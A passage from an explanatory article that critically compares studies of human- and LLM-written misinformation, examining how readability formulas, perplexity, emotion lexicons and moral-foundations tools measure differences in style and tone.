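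ChatGPT would normally leave such faults out of its version, so comparing the two would partly measure how clean the files were. This would explain the direction and size of the result, and why Coleman-Liau separated the articles better than the Flesch reading ease score, which counts syllables. It remains conjecture until somebody recalculates Coleman-Liau on cleaned articles, which would be quick for anyone with the dataset.

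For now, the rewriting study is weak evidence that machine-written misinformation is easier to read, especially since it uses a different readability index from the other comparisons. There is more support for the opposite finding, that it is harder to read, but the expert-rhetoric result shows that this also depends on the prompt. Only nine of the 44 studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey used more than one prompt, and none of the nine focused on how the prompts changed the language.

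### What the formulas leave out

None of these formulas takes account of meaning. Reversing the word order of every sentence in the town clock example would turn it into nonsense but leave both its grades unchanged. The formulas also don't measure how familiar a word is. "Watchmaker" counts as hard because it has three syllables and ten letters, though most children could work it out, while "fief" counts as easy because it is short.

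Readability formulas also ignore sentence structure, apart from length. A 20-word sentence that lists things in order is much easier to follow than one of the same length with a clause inserted in the middle. Carrasco-Farré acknowledges that his measures ignore cultural references and idioms. Chong and colleagues call the Flesch-Kincaid grade simplistic and note that writers can exploit it.

The formulas are especially erratic on single sentences. Carrasco-Farré's example of an easy sentence, "The cat sat on the mat", gets a Flesch-Kincaid grade of −1.5. The invented sentence about amplified music and resident waterfowl in the first section gets a grade of about 21, which corresponds to doctoral study.

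Replacing a one-syllable word with a four-syllable one adds 1.8 grades to a 20-word claim but only 0.14 to a 250-word argument. Political claims also often contain figures, and their scores depend on how many syllables the software counts in each figure. One of the two claims printed in the persona study includes "80%". It scores 9.9 if the software counts that as one syllable, and 11.7 if it counts the four syllables a reader would say.

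If the original claims contained more numbers than the model's versions, and the software undercounted the syllables in those numbers, the originals would seem easier to read than they are. Averaging over thousands of claims would not remove this bias.

### Whether readers find the text harder

Even an accurate grade is only a prediction about readers. Rudolf Flesch, who devised the reading ease score, wrote in 1948 that children's answers to test questions were not the best criterion. Data on how easily adults read would be far better, he wrote, but none existed.

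Gruteke Klein and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 638 adults who read paragraphs from 30 *Guardian* articles, either in the original version or in a simpler one written by language teachers. About 106 people read each version of each paragraph. The researchers then tested whether readability formulas could predict where the simpler wording had helped. If a formula works, the paragraphs whose grade fell most should show the largest gains in reading ease, as measured by shorter pauses on words, more skipped words and fewer backward glances.

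On average, simplification cut reading time per word by 12 milliseconds for native English speakers and by 32 milliseconds for other readers. But the readability formulas poorly predicted which texts had become easier. Their correlations with the change in eye movements were low and often not statistically significant, for both paragraphs and single sentences. Coleman-Liau was among the better formulas, probably because it closely tracks word length, which affects reading time. Asking 2025 models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 to grade the texts worked no better.

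The experiment is especially useful here because it compared two versions of the same content. When the researchers compared different texts instead, most of the formulas appeared to perform better, which suggests that readability scores partly reflect the subject of a text. The persona study may have the same problem, since many of its generated claims drifted from the point of the original.

We should therefore be cautious about Chong and colleagues' conclusion that generated claims need a higher level of education and more mental effort to understand. They did not test comprehension or measure reading time. They asked 30 university graduates to rate a sample of the generated claims for fluency, defined as grammar, clarity and readability, and most of the ratings were high. Although graduates are not typical readers and did not rate the original claims for comparison, they do not seem to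 have struggled with the generated ones.

Researchers also disagree about what a higher grade would mean for persuasion. Carrasco-Farré treats it as a sign that a text takes more effort to read, which much of the research he cites links to weaker persuasion, yet Claude's harder arguments were as persuasive as the human ones. Borah and colleagues, by contrast, cite earlier research that linked complex text with persuasiveness, and treat their models' higher scores as evidence that the models are more persuasive. That inference rests on the formula and is weak evidence of how actual readers respond. In *A Cross-Cultural Assessment of Human Ability to Detect LLM-Generated Fake News*, a small difference in reading ease between true articles and machine-written fake ones did not appear to help people tell them apart.

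Surprisal, or how unexpected each word is given the words before it, best predicted reading ease in the eye-tracking experiment. In the persona study, the generated claims were more predictable than the originals on a measure of this kind, which suggests they were easier to read despite their much higher grade levels.

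## Measuring vocabulary and predictability

Readability formulas measure the length of words and sentences but not whether words repeat. A text that repeats the same twenty short words can get the same grade as one that uses two hundred different short words. In the 2022 fingerprint study, Carrasco-Farré therefore paired the Flesch-Kincaid grade with a measure of vocabulary. He argued that a wider vocabulary lets a writer express more complex ideas, which take more effort to follow, and he used the two measures together to estimate a reader's cognitive effort.

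Two later comparisons of human and LLM writing, the persona study and the argument study, use the same pairing. Both report "perplexity" as their vocabulary measure, but they define it differently, and their results appear to be opposite.

### Counting different words

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, which divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. "Ducks follow other ducks" has three different words out of four, so its ratio is 0.75. Carrasco-Farré rejected this ratio because it tends to fall as a text gets longer.

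He used word-entropy perplexity instead, which starts from the share of the text that each word takes up:

> H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)
>
> word-entropy perplexity = 2^H

Here p(x) is the number of times the word x appears, divided by the number of words in the text. In "Ducks sleep after dark", every word has a share of 1/4, so H is 2 and the perplexity is 2², or 4. "Ducks follow other ducks" repeats a word, so the shares are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, H is 1.5, and the perplexity is about 2.83, more than a quarter lower.

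This measure depends on length too, but in the opposite direction. No four-word text can score above 4, while a 250-word text could in theory reach 250. The town clock text from the previous section shows both effects:

| Part of the text | Words | Type-token ratio | Word-entropy perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 5 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| First two sentences | 11 | 1.00 | 11.0 |
| All three sentences | 25 | 0.84 | 19.6 |

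One score has dropped and the other has almost quadrupled, even though the style is the same throughout. Word-entropy scores are therefore comparable only between texts of similar length. For example, the human-written arguments in the argument study averaged 102.69, and the fake news in the 2022 study averaged 142.56. But the arguments had about 250 words and the median news article had 461, so the higher score doesn't mean that fake news has a richer vocabulary.

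Article length also casts some doubt on the 2022 finding that misinformation is 15% less lexically diverse than reliable news. The articles ranged from 201 to 1,961 words, and Carrasco-Farré adjusted his count of moral words for length but not the vocabulary scores. If the newspapers ran longer articles than the other sites, that alone would have raised their scores.

### Two meanings of perplexity

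Model perplexity shows how poorly a language model predicts a text. The model goes through the text from left to right and assigns a probability to each word (or word fragment), given the words before it. Less probable words have higher surprisal, and the perplexity comes from the average:

> surprisal = −log₂(probability of the word, given the words before it)
>
> model perplexity = 2^(average surprisal)

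Low perplexity means that the wording is predictable. If a model gives three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their surprisals are 1, 2 and 3 bits. The average is 2, so the perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as if four words had been equally likely at every step.

The two kinds of perplexity share a name because their formulas are closely related, but they get their probabilities from different sources. Word-entropy perplexity uses only the text's own word counts, so shuffling the words doesn't change it. Model perplexity uses what a model has learned from other texts, and shuffling the words would raise it sharply. Carrasco-Farré (2022) blurs this distinction by writing that a perplexity of 5 means the next word can be predicted one time in five, although his measure ignores which words came before.

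In the persona study, Chong and colleagues cite the 2022 study for their perplexity measure, but they calculated perplexity with GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Carrasco-Farré used word entropy again in the argument study.

| | Persona study | Argument study |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of perplexity | Model (GPT-2) | Word-entropy |
| A higher score means | Less predictable wording | Wider spread of vocabulary |
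| Length requested from the model | 20 words | About 250 words |
| Human texts | 57.0 (median) | 102.69 (mean) |
| Machine texts | 42.4 to 51.5 (medians) | 111.39 (mean) |

Machine text has the lower perplexity in one study and the higher perplexity in the other. The two results don't contradict each other, because a text can have a varied vocabulary and still be predictable. These invented sentences have twelve words each:

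> The council will review the proposal and publish its findings next spring.

> Trombones fear ducks, ducks fear trombones, and trombones and ducks fear Tuesday.

The first sentence repeats only "the" and has a word-entropy perplexity of 10.7. The second uses only five different words and scores 4.7. The second would almost certainly be harder for a language model to predict, so the two measures would rank the sentences in opposite orders. Machine prose may well resemble the first sentence, with many different words in predictable places. To test this, researchers would have to calculate both measures on the same texts, which neither study did.

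### What the two results show

In the persona study, Llama wrote about as many highly predictable claims as people did but far fewer surprising ones, a difference the medians don't show. The lower quartile was 32.8 for the original claims and 29.7 to 35.5 for the generated ones. The upper quartile was 107.2 for the originals, compared with 66.3 to 79.3 for the generated claims. The political role had a small effect. In every round, the Moderate's claims were the least predictable and the Democrat's the most.

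One would expect some of this from any machine text, since language models write by choosing probable words and GPT-2 learned from broadly similar material. The original claims may also include more names, figures and spoken phrasing, which are hard to predict. Length could add to the gap, because the first words of a text have little or no context to predict them from, and they make up a larger share of a shorter claim.

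Chong and colleagues conclude that the generated claims rely on "a more consistent vocabulary set". GPT-2's predictions can't establish that, and the researchers acknowledge that perplexity only loosely reflects lexical diversity. Word entropy would be no better for single claims of this length, because any 20-word claim with no repeated words scores exactly 20. A better test would pool the claims from each source and count the different words in samples of equal size. The samples should include only one generated claim per original, since the model wrote 15 versions of each and these would share vocabulary.

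The argument study measured vocabulary spread, and Claude's arguments scored about 8% higher than the human ones. The reported confidence interval for the difference is 7.4 to 10.0 points, but each text seems to have entered the analysis three times, and allowing for that widens the interval to roughly 6.4 to 11.0. Vocabulary spread depended less on the prompt than grade level did. Claude scored higher under all four prompts, including the one for expert rhetoric, where the difference in readability disappeared.

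Length is again the main uncertainty, because Carrasco-Farré does not report how close the people and the model came to their shared target of 250 words. The news articles in his 2022 study were about twice as long as these arguments and scored about one and a half times as high. If scores grow with length at that rate, an extra 40 words or so in Claude's arguments would account for the whole gap. Anthropic has published the arguments, so anyone could check this by cutting them all to the same length.

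### Whether models use a narrower vocabulary

Most earlier research found the opposite of what the argument study found. In their survey, Terčon and Dobrovoljc write that researchers almost always find machine text less lexically diverse than human text, and they cite seven studies with this result and two with conflicting results. Other studies in the survey found that models repeat words, phrases and grammatical patterns more often than people do.

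One of the seven shows how to deal with length. For *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2024) collected 13,371 articles from *The New York Times*. They gave six models each headline and the first three words of the opening paragraph, and let the models continue. They then compared the results with the journalists' own paragraphs on two measures:

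- The standardised type-token ratio joins all the texts from one source, cuts them into segments of 1,000 words and punctuation marks, and averages the ratio across segments. People scored 0.491 and the models between 0.424 and 0.466.
- The measure of textual lexical diversity (MTLD) is based on how long a text runs, on average, before its type-token ratio drops below 0.72. People scored 96.5, the four LLaMA models between 89.8 and 94.6, Mistral 86.3 and Falcon 57.4.

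People had the widest vocabulary on both measures, but the best models came close on the second. Model family mattered more than size. The largest LLaMA model, with 65 billion parameters, scored only slightly higher than the 7-billion version. The standardised ratio also reflects variety across texts, because each 1,000-word segment spans many opening paragraphs. A model that used the same stock phrases in every article would score low even if no single paragraph were repetitive.

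Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested early models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and the articles were ordinary news rather than misinformation. The wider literature is also dated. Of the 44 studies in Terčon and Dobrovoljc's survey, 25 used GPT-3.5 and 40 examined English. In one study the survey describes, GPT-3.5 was less lexically diverse than people, but GPT-4 was more diverse than people. Claude 3 Opus and the generated texts that Shan and colleagues measured in 2026 fit the same trend. A narrow vocabulary may therefore be more characteristic of earlier models than of machine writing in general.

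The Portuguese study by Rodrigues and colleagues complicates this, because its results vary by model and by whether the story is true. It found that human writers had the most varied vocabulary in fake news, but GPT-4o surpassed the journalists in real news. Llama's vocabulary was more restricted in both.

These rankings largely follow article length. All three models wrote longer fake news than people did, and people's fake news had the most varied vocabulary. In real news, GPT-4o tended to write short articles and scored highest for variety, while Llama wrote the longest and scored low. Measures like the type-token ratio tend to fall as texts get longer, so they would produce much the same rankings even if people and models had equally wide vocabularies. The same doubt applies to the rewriting study, in which the type-token ratio was one of the features that best separated human articles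 from ChatGPT's. The Portuguese result is weak evidence that people use a richer vocabulary when they write fake news. Rodrigues and colleagues could strengthen it by comparing the first 200 words of each article.

### Uniformity

The studies agree more about variation, which is lower in machine text. In the Portuguese study, human articles varied widely in length, while those from GPT-4o and Mistral clustered around their averages, for true and false stories alike. Terčon and Dobrovoljc cite two studies in which sentence length varied less in machine text. It also varied less in the *New York Times* comparison, where about 12% of the human sentences had more than 40 words, compared with 4% to 6% of each model's.

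In the persona study, the generated claims varied less than the original claims in both predictability and reading difficulty. The middle half of the original claims had a spread of 74.4 points of model perplexity and 5.0 school grades. For the generated claims, the spread was between 36.6 and 44.8 points and between 3.7 and 4.2 grades. The 20-word limit probably explains some of the narrower spread in grades.

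False stories from different models also have some distinctive words in common. Rodrigues and colleagues looked for the terms that most distinguished each model's false stories from the human ones. "Importância" (importance) was near the top for all three models, at roughly 47 to 74 times its frequency in the human stories. Everyday connecting words such as "so" and "because" were much more common in the human stories. The exact multiples mean little, because with only about 100 false stories from each source, a word that people hardly used can produce a huge ratio. Still, it is striking that the same word stood out in models from three different companies.

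Jaeger and colleagues likewise describe ChatGPT's false articles as more uniform in style than the originals. Leftover web text could be a cause here too, since it would make the scores vary more among the originals but not among the rewrites.

A more general problem is that these studies compare one model, or a few, with many human writers. The Portuguese false stories came from various unreliable sources, each with its own habits and preferred length, while each model wrote all its stories from the same kind of prompt. A hundred articles by one journalist would also look uniform next to a hundred articles by different people. To find out whether models are unusually uniform, researchers would need to compare each model with individual writers, or vary the prompts as widely as human assignments vary.

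## Measuring emotional appeal

Researchers can measure a text's sentiment (whether its wording is positive or negative), its intensity (how much emotional wording it contains, positive or negative), or particular emotions such as anger, fear or joy. Readability and vocabulary scores do not capture these differences.

Two invented sentences show how sentiment and intensity can differ:

> The band plays from noon until six.

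> I love the band and hate the ducks.

In the second sentence, a positive word and a negative word cancel out, so both sentences have neutral sentiment even though the second is far more intense. Sentiment also can't distinguish a furious text from a frightened one, because both are negative.

### Word lists and trained classifiers

The simplest tools look up each word of a text in a list. The argument study used AFINN, which gives emotional words a score from −5 to +5. A program sums the scores, so "love" (+3) and "hate" (−3) add up to zero. The rewriting study used the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which links words to emotions such as anger, fear, joy and trust. The Portuguese study used Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), software that reports the percentage of a text's words in categories such as positive emotion, anger and anxiety.

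AFINN totals tend to move further from zero as a text gets longer, so they are comparable only between texts of similar length. NRC and LIWC results are usually shares of the text's total words, which avoids this problem.

Word counting works reasonably well on average. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* (2020) cites research in which LIWC scores correlated well with the emotions people reported feeling about the pandemic. It can still go badly wrong on a single sentence, such as this invented one:

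> Duck broth ends all pain, fear and worry.

AFINN scores this sentence at −7, and three of its eight words are counted as negative, but most people would read it as good news. A trained classifier, which learns from labelled examples and takes the whole sentence into account, should label it positive. Scoring good news as negative matters here because miracle cures are common in health misinformation.

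The persona study's classifier, which was trained on tweets, labels each claim as negative, neutral or positive, so a mild complaint and a furious one get the same label. Chong and colleagues warn that such classifiers can introduce bias. It is also harder to find out why a classifier produced a label than to check which words in a text matched a word list.

### Political claims become more positive

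Chong and colleagues report sentiment as counts of claims, which is misleading because the second and third rounds each contain twice as many claims as the first. For example, the Democrat's negative claims rise from 365 to 598 between the first two rounds, but their share falls from 54% to 44%. The table converts the counts to shares.

| Claims | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
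| Originals | 41% | 52% | 7% |
| Round 1, Democrat | 54% | 26% | 20% |
| Round 1, Moderate | 22% | 59% | 19% |
| Round 1, Republican | 47% | 29% | 24% |
| Round 2, Democrat | 44% | 32% | 24% |
| Round 2, Moderate | 22% | 56% | 22% |
| Round 2, Republican | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| Round 3, Democrat | 40% | 32% | 28% |
| Round 3, Moderate | 16% | 56% | 28% |
| Round 3, Republican | 36% | 34% | 30% |

Chong and colleagues emphasise that the Democrat and the Republican produce more negative claims while the Moderate stays mostly neutral. This describes the most common label for each role in every round, but omits the larger rise in positive claims across all three roles.

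In the first round, 41% of the claims generated across the three roles were negative, the same share as for the original speakers, but 21% were positive, compared with 7% of the originals. By the third round, 31% of the generated claims were negative and 28% were positive. The Democrat role, the most negative of the three, was by then also slightly less negative than the original speakers.

In the first round, the partisan roles mainly made claims less neutral. Compared with the originals, the Democrat's claims were about 12 percentage points more likely to be negative and 13 points more likely to be positive. For the Republican, negative claims rose by 6 points and positive claims by 17. At least half of the change was therefore toward positive claims, which a study that measured only negativity would have missed.

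The low starting point may explain some of the rise. Only 7% of the originals were positive, probably because accusations attract more fact-checks than praise does. Almost any restatement that drifted from the originals would become more positive. However, the positive share kept growing after the first round, when the claims drifted hardly any further, so drift is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

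Another possibility is that the model turned accusations into proposals. Chong and colleagues acknowledge that some generated claims may be closer to opinions or recommendations than checkable statements. A call to protect hospitals sounds positive, even if the original claim accused somebody of closing them. Sorting a sample of claims into accusations and proposals would show how much this matters.

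### More positive words and less anger

The Portuguese study found differences in the same direction, using a different measure, longer texts and three other models. The table shows how the models' articles differed from the human ones, with a range across the three models.

| Kind of word | False news | True news |
|---|---|---|
| All emotional words | +42% to +67% | +96% to +111% |
| Positive emotion | +70% to +79% | +114% to +133% |
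| Negative emotion, overall | +5% to +22% (not significant) | +20% to +44% (not significant) |
| Anxiety | −46% to −39% | +5% to +57% (not significant) |
| Anger | −51% to −33% | −23% to −15% (significant for two models) |
| Sadness | −18% to +37% (significant falls for two models) | −39% to −23% (significant for two models) |

The models consistently reduced anger, but overall negative emotion did not change significantly in either kind of news. Rodrigues and colleagues nevertheless write that the models consistently reduced negative emotions, especially anger and sadness. LIWC's overall category includes anger, anxiety, sadness and general negative words. Since words for anger and anxiety became rarer in false news while the total held steady, milder or more general negative words probably became more common.

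The positive tilt is stronger in true news than in false news, so it isn't specific to machine-written falsehoods. But the drop in anger is larger in false news, perhaps because people who write false stories express more anger than professional journalists do. A model that writes both kinds of story in the same calm tone would then differ more from the people who write false ones.

The exact percentages should be treated with some caution because they do not appear to compare total word counts. LIWC's category for all emotional words consists almost entirely of positive and negative ones, and the human articles were the same in every comparison. If the percentages compared total word counts, they would therefore imply the same share of positive words among the human authors' emotional words each time. The results for false news instead imply a share of 57% in the comparison with GPT-4o,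 66% with Mistral and 79% with Llama.

The figures are therefore probably averages of the percentage change from each human article to its machine counterpart. If a human article has one positive word and the machine version has four, that counts as a 300% increase, so a few such pairs can inflate the average. The significance tests compared ranks, so extreme pairs affect them less, and the direction of the changes is more reliable than their size.

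The differences may also amount to very few words. Rodrigues and colleagues report relative changes without the underlying frequencies. If anger words made up 0.3% of a 300-word article, the article would contain about one, and a 40% drop would remove less than half a word on average. Someone reading a single article might not notice such a difference, even if it were consistent across 100 articles.

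If the pattern holds more widely, it undermines part of the 2022 fingerprint, in which misinformation was much more negative than reliable news. A machine-written version of a false story may contain as much negative wording overall as the human-written one, but much less anger and more positive wording to offset the negativity.

### People and a model rewriting the same texts

The rewriting study had no human rewrites to compare with ChatGPT's. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) compared rewrites by people and Llama 3.3 of short personal stories, some true and some invented. Both were instructed to keep a story's meaning but reword it so that a lie-detecting classifier would change its label.

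The model's rewrites scored 15.3 points higher than the originals on LIWC's tone scale, which runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores for more positive text. The human rewrites scored about one point lower than their originals. The model raised the share of positive words by 1.84 percentage points and left the share of negative words almost unchanged. The human rewrites changed neither share. In one example, Llama rewrote an account of breakfast with a niece to describe "a perfect day" that would create "lasting memories".

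The rise in tone did not depend significantly on whether the model was trying to make a false story seem true or a true story seem false. This suggests that the rise reflects the model's usual style more than a deliberate tactic. The 15-point rise is also smaller than it sounds, since a 1.84-percentage-point increase in positive words adds only about two such words to a 120-word story.

People did the same rewriting task without producing the positive tilt, which is good evidence that the tilt comes from the model and not just from the task. But the texts were personal stories, not misinformation. Pfründer and colleagues also tried two newer models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3, but analysed the language of only Llama's rewrites. The Portuguese study used the same Llama model, so its Llama results are not fully independent of these.

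### Two studies that found little difference

In the argument study, the average AFINN score was 0.98 for people and 1.00 for Claude (p = .98). Carrasco-Farré gives a confidence interval of −1.39 to 1.36 for the difference. Each text appears to have been counted three times, and correcting for this widens the interval to about 2.4 points in either direction, which is still less than the score of the single word "love". Any real difference in average sentiment must therefore be small for a text of 250 words.

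The result is less informative about intensity, because Claude could have used more positive words and more negative words than people did and still ended up with the same total. Carrasco-Farré describes the result as showing no difference in emotional content and suggests that Claude may have avoided overemotional language to appear objective, but a total near zero doesn't show that. Counting positive and negative words separately would settle the question, and Carrasco-Farré recommends studying intensity more closely.

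The tone of the arguments barely depended on the prompt. Only those written under the expert-rhetoric prompt were slightly more positive than the human ones (p = .036), and this difference would probably not be significant after correcting for the triple counting.

Compared with the other studies, this one may also have left less room for LLM text to be more positive than human text. Its human writers were defending a position for a bonus, so they had no particular reason to write angrily, whereas those in the Portuguese study included people writing for unreliable outlets.

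In the rewriting study, most emotion features had an AUC close to 0.5, so the share of fearful or joyful words in an article barely helped to tell whether a person or ChatGPT had written it. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of fake news may have a similar emotional tone.

That conclusion is plausible, but the test could have missed a modest difference. Jaeger and colleagues calculated these values on 200 articles. In a sample that size, a feature with no predictive value would often score between 0.42 and 0.58 by chance. A small but real shift towards positive words could produce a value in the same range.

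Scores from the NRC lexicon reflect a text's subject as well as its tone. For instance, the lexicon links "death" to fear and sadness, even in a dry report of how many people died. Because ChatGPT had to keep each article's false claims, it would have kept many of these emotion-linked words whatever tone it used.

The rewriting study and the Portuguese study may disagree about anger because their models received different inputs. In the rewriting study, ChatGPT could keep any angry wording from the full article, while the summaries in the Portuguese study may have contained none. But Llama made the personal stories more positive even though it had the full text, so a model given the original doesn't always preserve its tone.

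### When machine misinformation was more emotional

The best-known earlier comparison is *Synthetic Lies* (2023), in which Jiawei Zhou and colleagues at Georgia Tech studied COVID-19 misinformation. They collected more than 6,700 news reports and 5,600 social media posts written by people, selected the most representative topics and texts, and used these to prompt OpenAI's GPT-3.

In AIhub's *Understanding AI-generated misinformation and evaluating algorithmic and human solutions*, Zhou says that machine-written misinformation "carried more emotions" than human-written misinformation. It also tended to add details, express uncertainty, draw conclusions and imitate a personal tone. It mixed in true statements, sometimes using one fact to explain an unrelated one. When Zhou asked GPT-3 how COVID-19 vaccines could cause cancer, its answer cited a researcher, an institute and medical records.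 She found the answer persuasive despite having studied misinformation.

The two studies agree on overall emotional intensity but differ on particular emotions. The models in the Portuguese study also used more emotional words than people did, by 42% to 67% in false news. However, Rodrigues and colleagues note that anger, anxiety and sadness were less common in their machine texts than in the earlier English ones.

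The models may be the reason. GPT-3 dates from 2020, and developers have since done far more to train models on human feedback about which answers are helpful and harmless. Zhou later gave ChatGPT the same prompts and found that it corrected some of the false claims, but the article doesn't report any new measurements of ChatGPT's tone.

The comparison texts differ too. Zhou's were in English and about a single frightening subject, while the Portuguese articles also covered sport, finance and traffic cameras. Human-written misinformation about COVID-19 may have been unusually unemotional, making it easy for LLM text to be more emotional. *An Exploratory Study of COVID-19 Misinformation on Twitter* found that tweets containing misinformation used both positive and negative emotion words less often than other tweets about the disease. Sikosana and colleagues later found more fear words in false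 posts, so the human baseline depends on which posts researchers collect.

We can't yet tell how much of the difference comes from newer models and how much from the subject and language. The most useful test would be to generate texts on Zhou's original topics with current models and score the old and new texts with the same software.

### How prompts change the tone

A model's tone depends heavily on the prompt. In the first round of the persona study, 54% of the Democrat persona's claims were negative, compared with 22% of the Moderate persona's. Both personas used the same model, original claims and background material, so the difference of 32 percentage points came from the assigned role alone. Overall, the model's claims were no more or less negative than those written by people.

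The requested format also affects emotional tone. According to AIhub, GPT-3 could turn the same information into an objective-sounding news story or a sympathetic social media post. A study of generated news articles may therefore find a calmer style than a study of generated posts, even if both use the same model and the same false claims.

*Mind What You Ask For* (Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz, Bajcar and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral on controversial subjects such as the death penalty, abortion and climate change. The researchers asked the models for emotional arguments, rational arguments or simply arguments that would change a person's mind, then scored the answers with LIWC.

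Asking the models for emotion increased their use of both positive and negative words, including words for anxiety and sadness. Almost every model still used more positive words than negative ones. The main exceptions were Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Emotional words made up as much as 11% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's text, although anxiety words made up less than 0.5%. GPT-4o had the highest share of sadness words, at 0.33%, about three times that of Llama 3 70B.

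Anger, by contrast, was more common when the models were asked for rational arguments than for emotional ones, and in most models the plain request produced the most. The plain request also produced the least positive wording, and eight of the 12 models were most negative in response to it. This may be because a model asked for emotion writes about loss, worry and hope, while one simply asked to win an argument criticises the other side.

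The emotional and rational requests described the reader's gender and personality, while the plain one did not, so some of the difference in the resulting texts may come from writing for a particular person. Comparing the emotional and rational requests is fairer because both included these descriptions. The study has no human-written texts, so it can show how a model's tone changes with the request but not whether its writing is angrier or calmer than people's.

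These results make it doubtful that machine-written misinformation has a fixed emotional tone. The tone leans positive in political claims, news and personal stories, but a plain request to argue about abortion or the death penalty can make a model's writing more negative. Researchers who want to describe a model's default tone should use several differently worded requests and report the results for each.

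### Does safety training remove anger?

Rodrigues and colleagues say the reduction in negative emotions likely results from "alignment mechanisms" that steer models away from upsetting or inappropriate material. Many people call this safety training, in which developers train a model to give helpful answers and avoid harmful ones. The explanation is reasonable, but they did not test it. That would require comparing models with and without such training, and all three models they studied had it.

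The persona study partly tests whether safety training causes the positive tilt, because it used an uncensored model. The model readily produced negative claims, especially in the role of a Democrat, but it still produced three to four times as many positive claims as the original speakers. If safety training were the only source of the tilt, removing the model's restrictions should have removed most of it.

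This result is evidence against the idea that refusing harmful requests causes the tilt, but it doesn't show that training on human feedback has no effect. Llama had already been through Meta's usual training before anyone uncensored it. Uncensoring makes the model less likely to refuse a request, but it may leave a pleasant, constructive style intact.

The six models that Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues tested on *New York Times* headlines are more informative because they had no such training. A classifier labelled each opening paragraph as neutral or as expressing one of six emotions.

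| Main emotion | Journalists | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Joy | 8.3% | 8.5% to 9.8% |
| Sadness | 8.5% | 8.8% to 9.7% |
| Fear | 10.8% | 8.3% to 9.3% |
| Disgust | 9.4% | 7.2% to 8.3% |
| Anger | 8.0% | 6.1% to 7.7% |
| Neutral | 52.2% | 53.7% to 56.6% |

Every model wrote more joyful paragraphs and fewer fearful or disgusted ones than the journalists. Muñoz-Ortiz and colleagues describe anger as roughly equal, although it was somewhat lower in all six models. A mild version of the tilt toward positive emotion therefore exists before any safety training.

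They suggest that developers may have caused some of it by removing toxic text from the training data. They also think that models without instruction training may be worse at keeping different writing styles apart. Another possible cause is that the models were given only a headline and three words, while the journalists knew the whole story, including any frightening details.

The shift toward positive emotion in these models is small. Joy rose by at most 18% in relative terms, while positive words rose by 70% to 79% in the Portuguese false news. The first figure counts paragraphs by their main emotion and the second counts words, so they aren't directly comparable. Still, the gap is large enough that later training may account for some of it.

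It is harder to argue that safety training removes anger specifically. The 12 models that Mieleszczenko-Kowszewicz and colleagues tested were ordinary commercial or openly available ones, and most produced their angriest text when simply asked to persuade, so safety training doesn't stop a model from writing angrily. The models in the Portuguese study may have written less angrily than people because they worked from a summary and a request for a news item, neither of which called for anger.

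The most likely explanation is a combination of three factors. Training data seems to give models a slight tendency towards pleasant or neutral wording, feedback from people who like agreeable answers probably strengthens it, and a neutral prompt does not counter it. Only the first factor has direct support so far, and that evidence comes from ordinary news.

Researchers could easily run a better test with the versions of Llama 3.1 that Meta published before and after training it to follow instructions, plus an available uncensored version. They could give all three the same headlines from false stories, let them continue the text, and measure positive words, anger and overall negativity separately. If the positive wording appeared mainly after the instruction training and remained in the uncensored version, the cause would be the style that models learn from feedback, not their reluctance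 to write harmful text.

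## Measuring moral framing

Moral language has to be measured separately because sentiment scores don't distinguish a moral accusation from a complaint about the weather. Most comparisons of people and LLMs use moral foundations theory, a psychological theory of the concerns people draw on when judging right and wrong.

### Moral foundations theory

The theory sorts moral concerns into five pairs, each with a virtue and a matching vice:

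- Care/harm is about suffering and compassion.
- Fairness/cheating is about justice, inequality and unfair treatment.
- Loyalty/betrayal is about obligations to one's group.
- Authority/subversion is about social order, obedience and respect.
- Purity/degradation, also called sanctity/degradation, is about keeping body and spirit clean, including through self-control.

Psychologists usually measure these concerns with a questionnaire. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a 30-question version that scores how much weight a person gives each pair. In the United States, liberals tend to stress care and fairness, while conservatives give more weight than liberals do to loyalty, authority and purity. This difference makes the theory attractive to researchers studying partisan misinformation.

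One criticism is that people may choose moral reasons to suit their politics, rather than base their politics on their morals. *Political Bias in LLMs* (2024) cites an *American Journal of Political Science* article, "Ideology justifies morality", which reports that political beliefs predict moral foundations. That finding is consistent with this criticism.

Critics also call the list of foundations somewhat arbitrary. The theory's supporters later added a sixth pair, liberty/oppression, and one collection of labelled Reddit posts splits fairness into equality and proportionality. The categories overlap as well. Some psychologists argue that people condemn things only when they see some harm in them, which would make harm part of every foundation.

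These objections matter less when the categories are used only to sort words. But they are a good reason not to treat a text's moral score as evidence of its author's values, especially when the author is a model that can generate arguments for either side.

### How a word list and a classifier score the same post

The argument study used a word list, the expanded Moral Foundations Dictionary. The persona study used a trained classifier. In *MoralBERT*, Preniqi, Ghinassi and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on hand-labelled social media posts. Each virtue and vice has its own version of the model, which estimates whether a post expresses it.

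One of their Reddit posts complains that "more and more space and laws protect these people in their host countries". Human annotators labelled it only as authority, but MoralBERT labelled it as both care and authority. A word list would probably label it as care, authority and loyalty, because the dictionary in the argument study contains "protect", "law" and "country". Both methods would therefore detect compassion in the post, even though its writer objects to these people being protected.

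The table compares this post with two others. The word-list column is an estimate based on the posts' wording, and the other labels are published results.

| Post | Human annotators | Word list | MoralBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complains that laws protect "these people" | Authority | Care, authority, loyalty | Care, authority |
| Doesn't "care" about gender parity in a cabinet, only that the best people get the jobs | Fairness | Care, fairness | Fairness |
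| Viruses have "no respect" for religion, and the sacred body needs proper care | Care, purity | Care, authority, purity | Care, purity |

A word list mislabels the second and third posts because it counts "care" and "respect" even when the writer negates them. The classifier labelled both correctly.

Quotations cause a similar problem. A word list finds harm in this invented sentence, although the speaker rejects the accusation:

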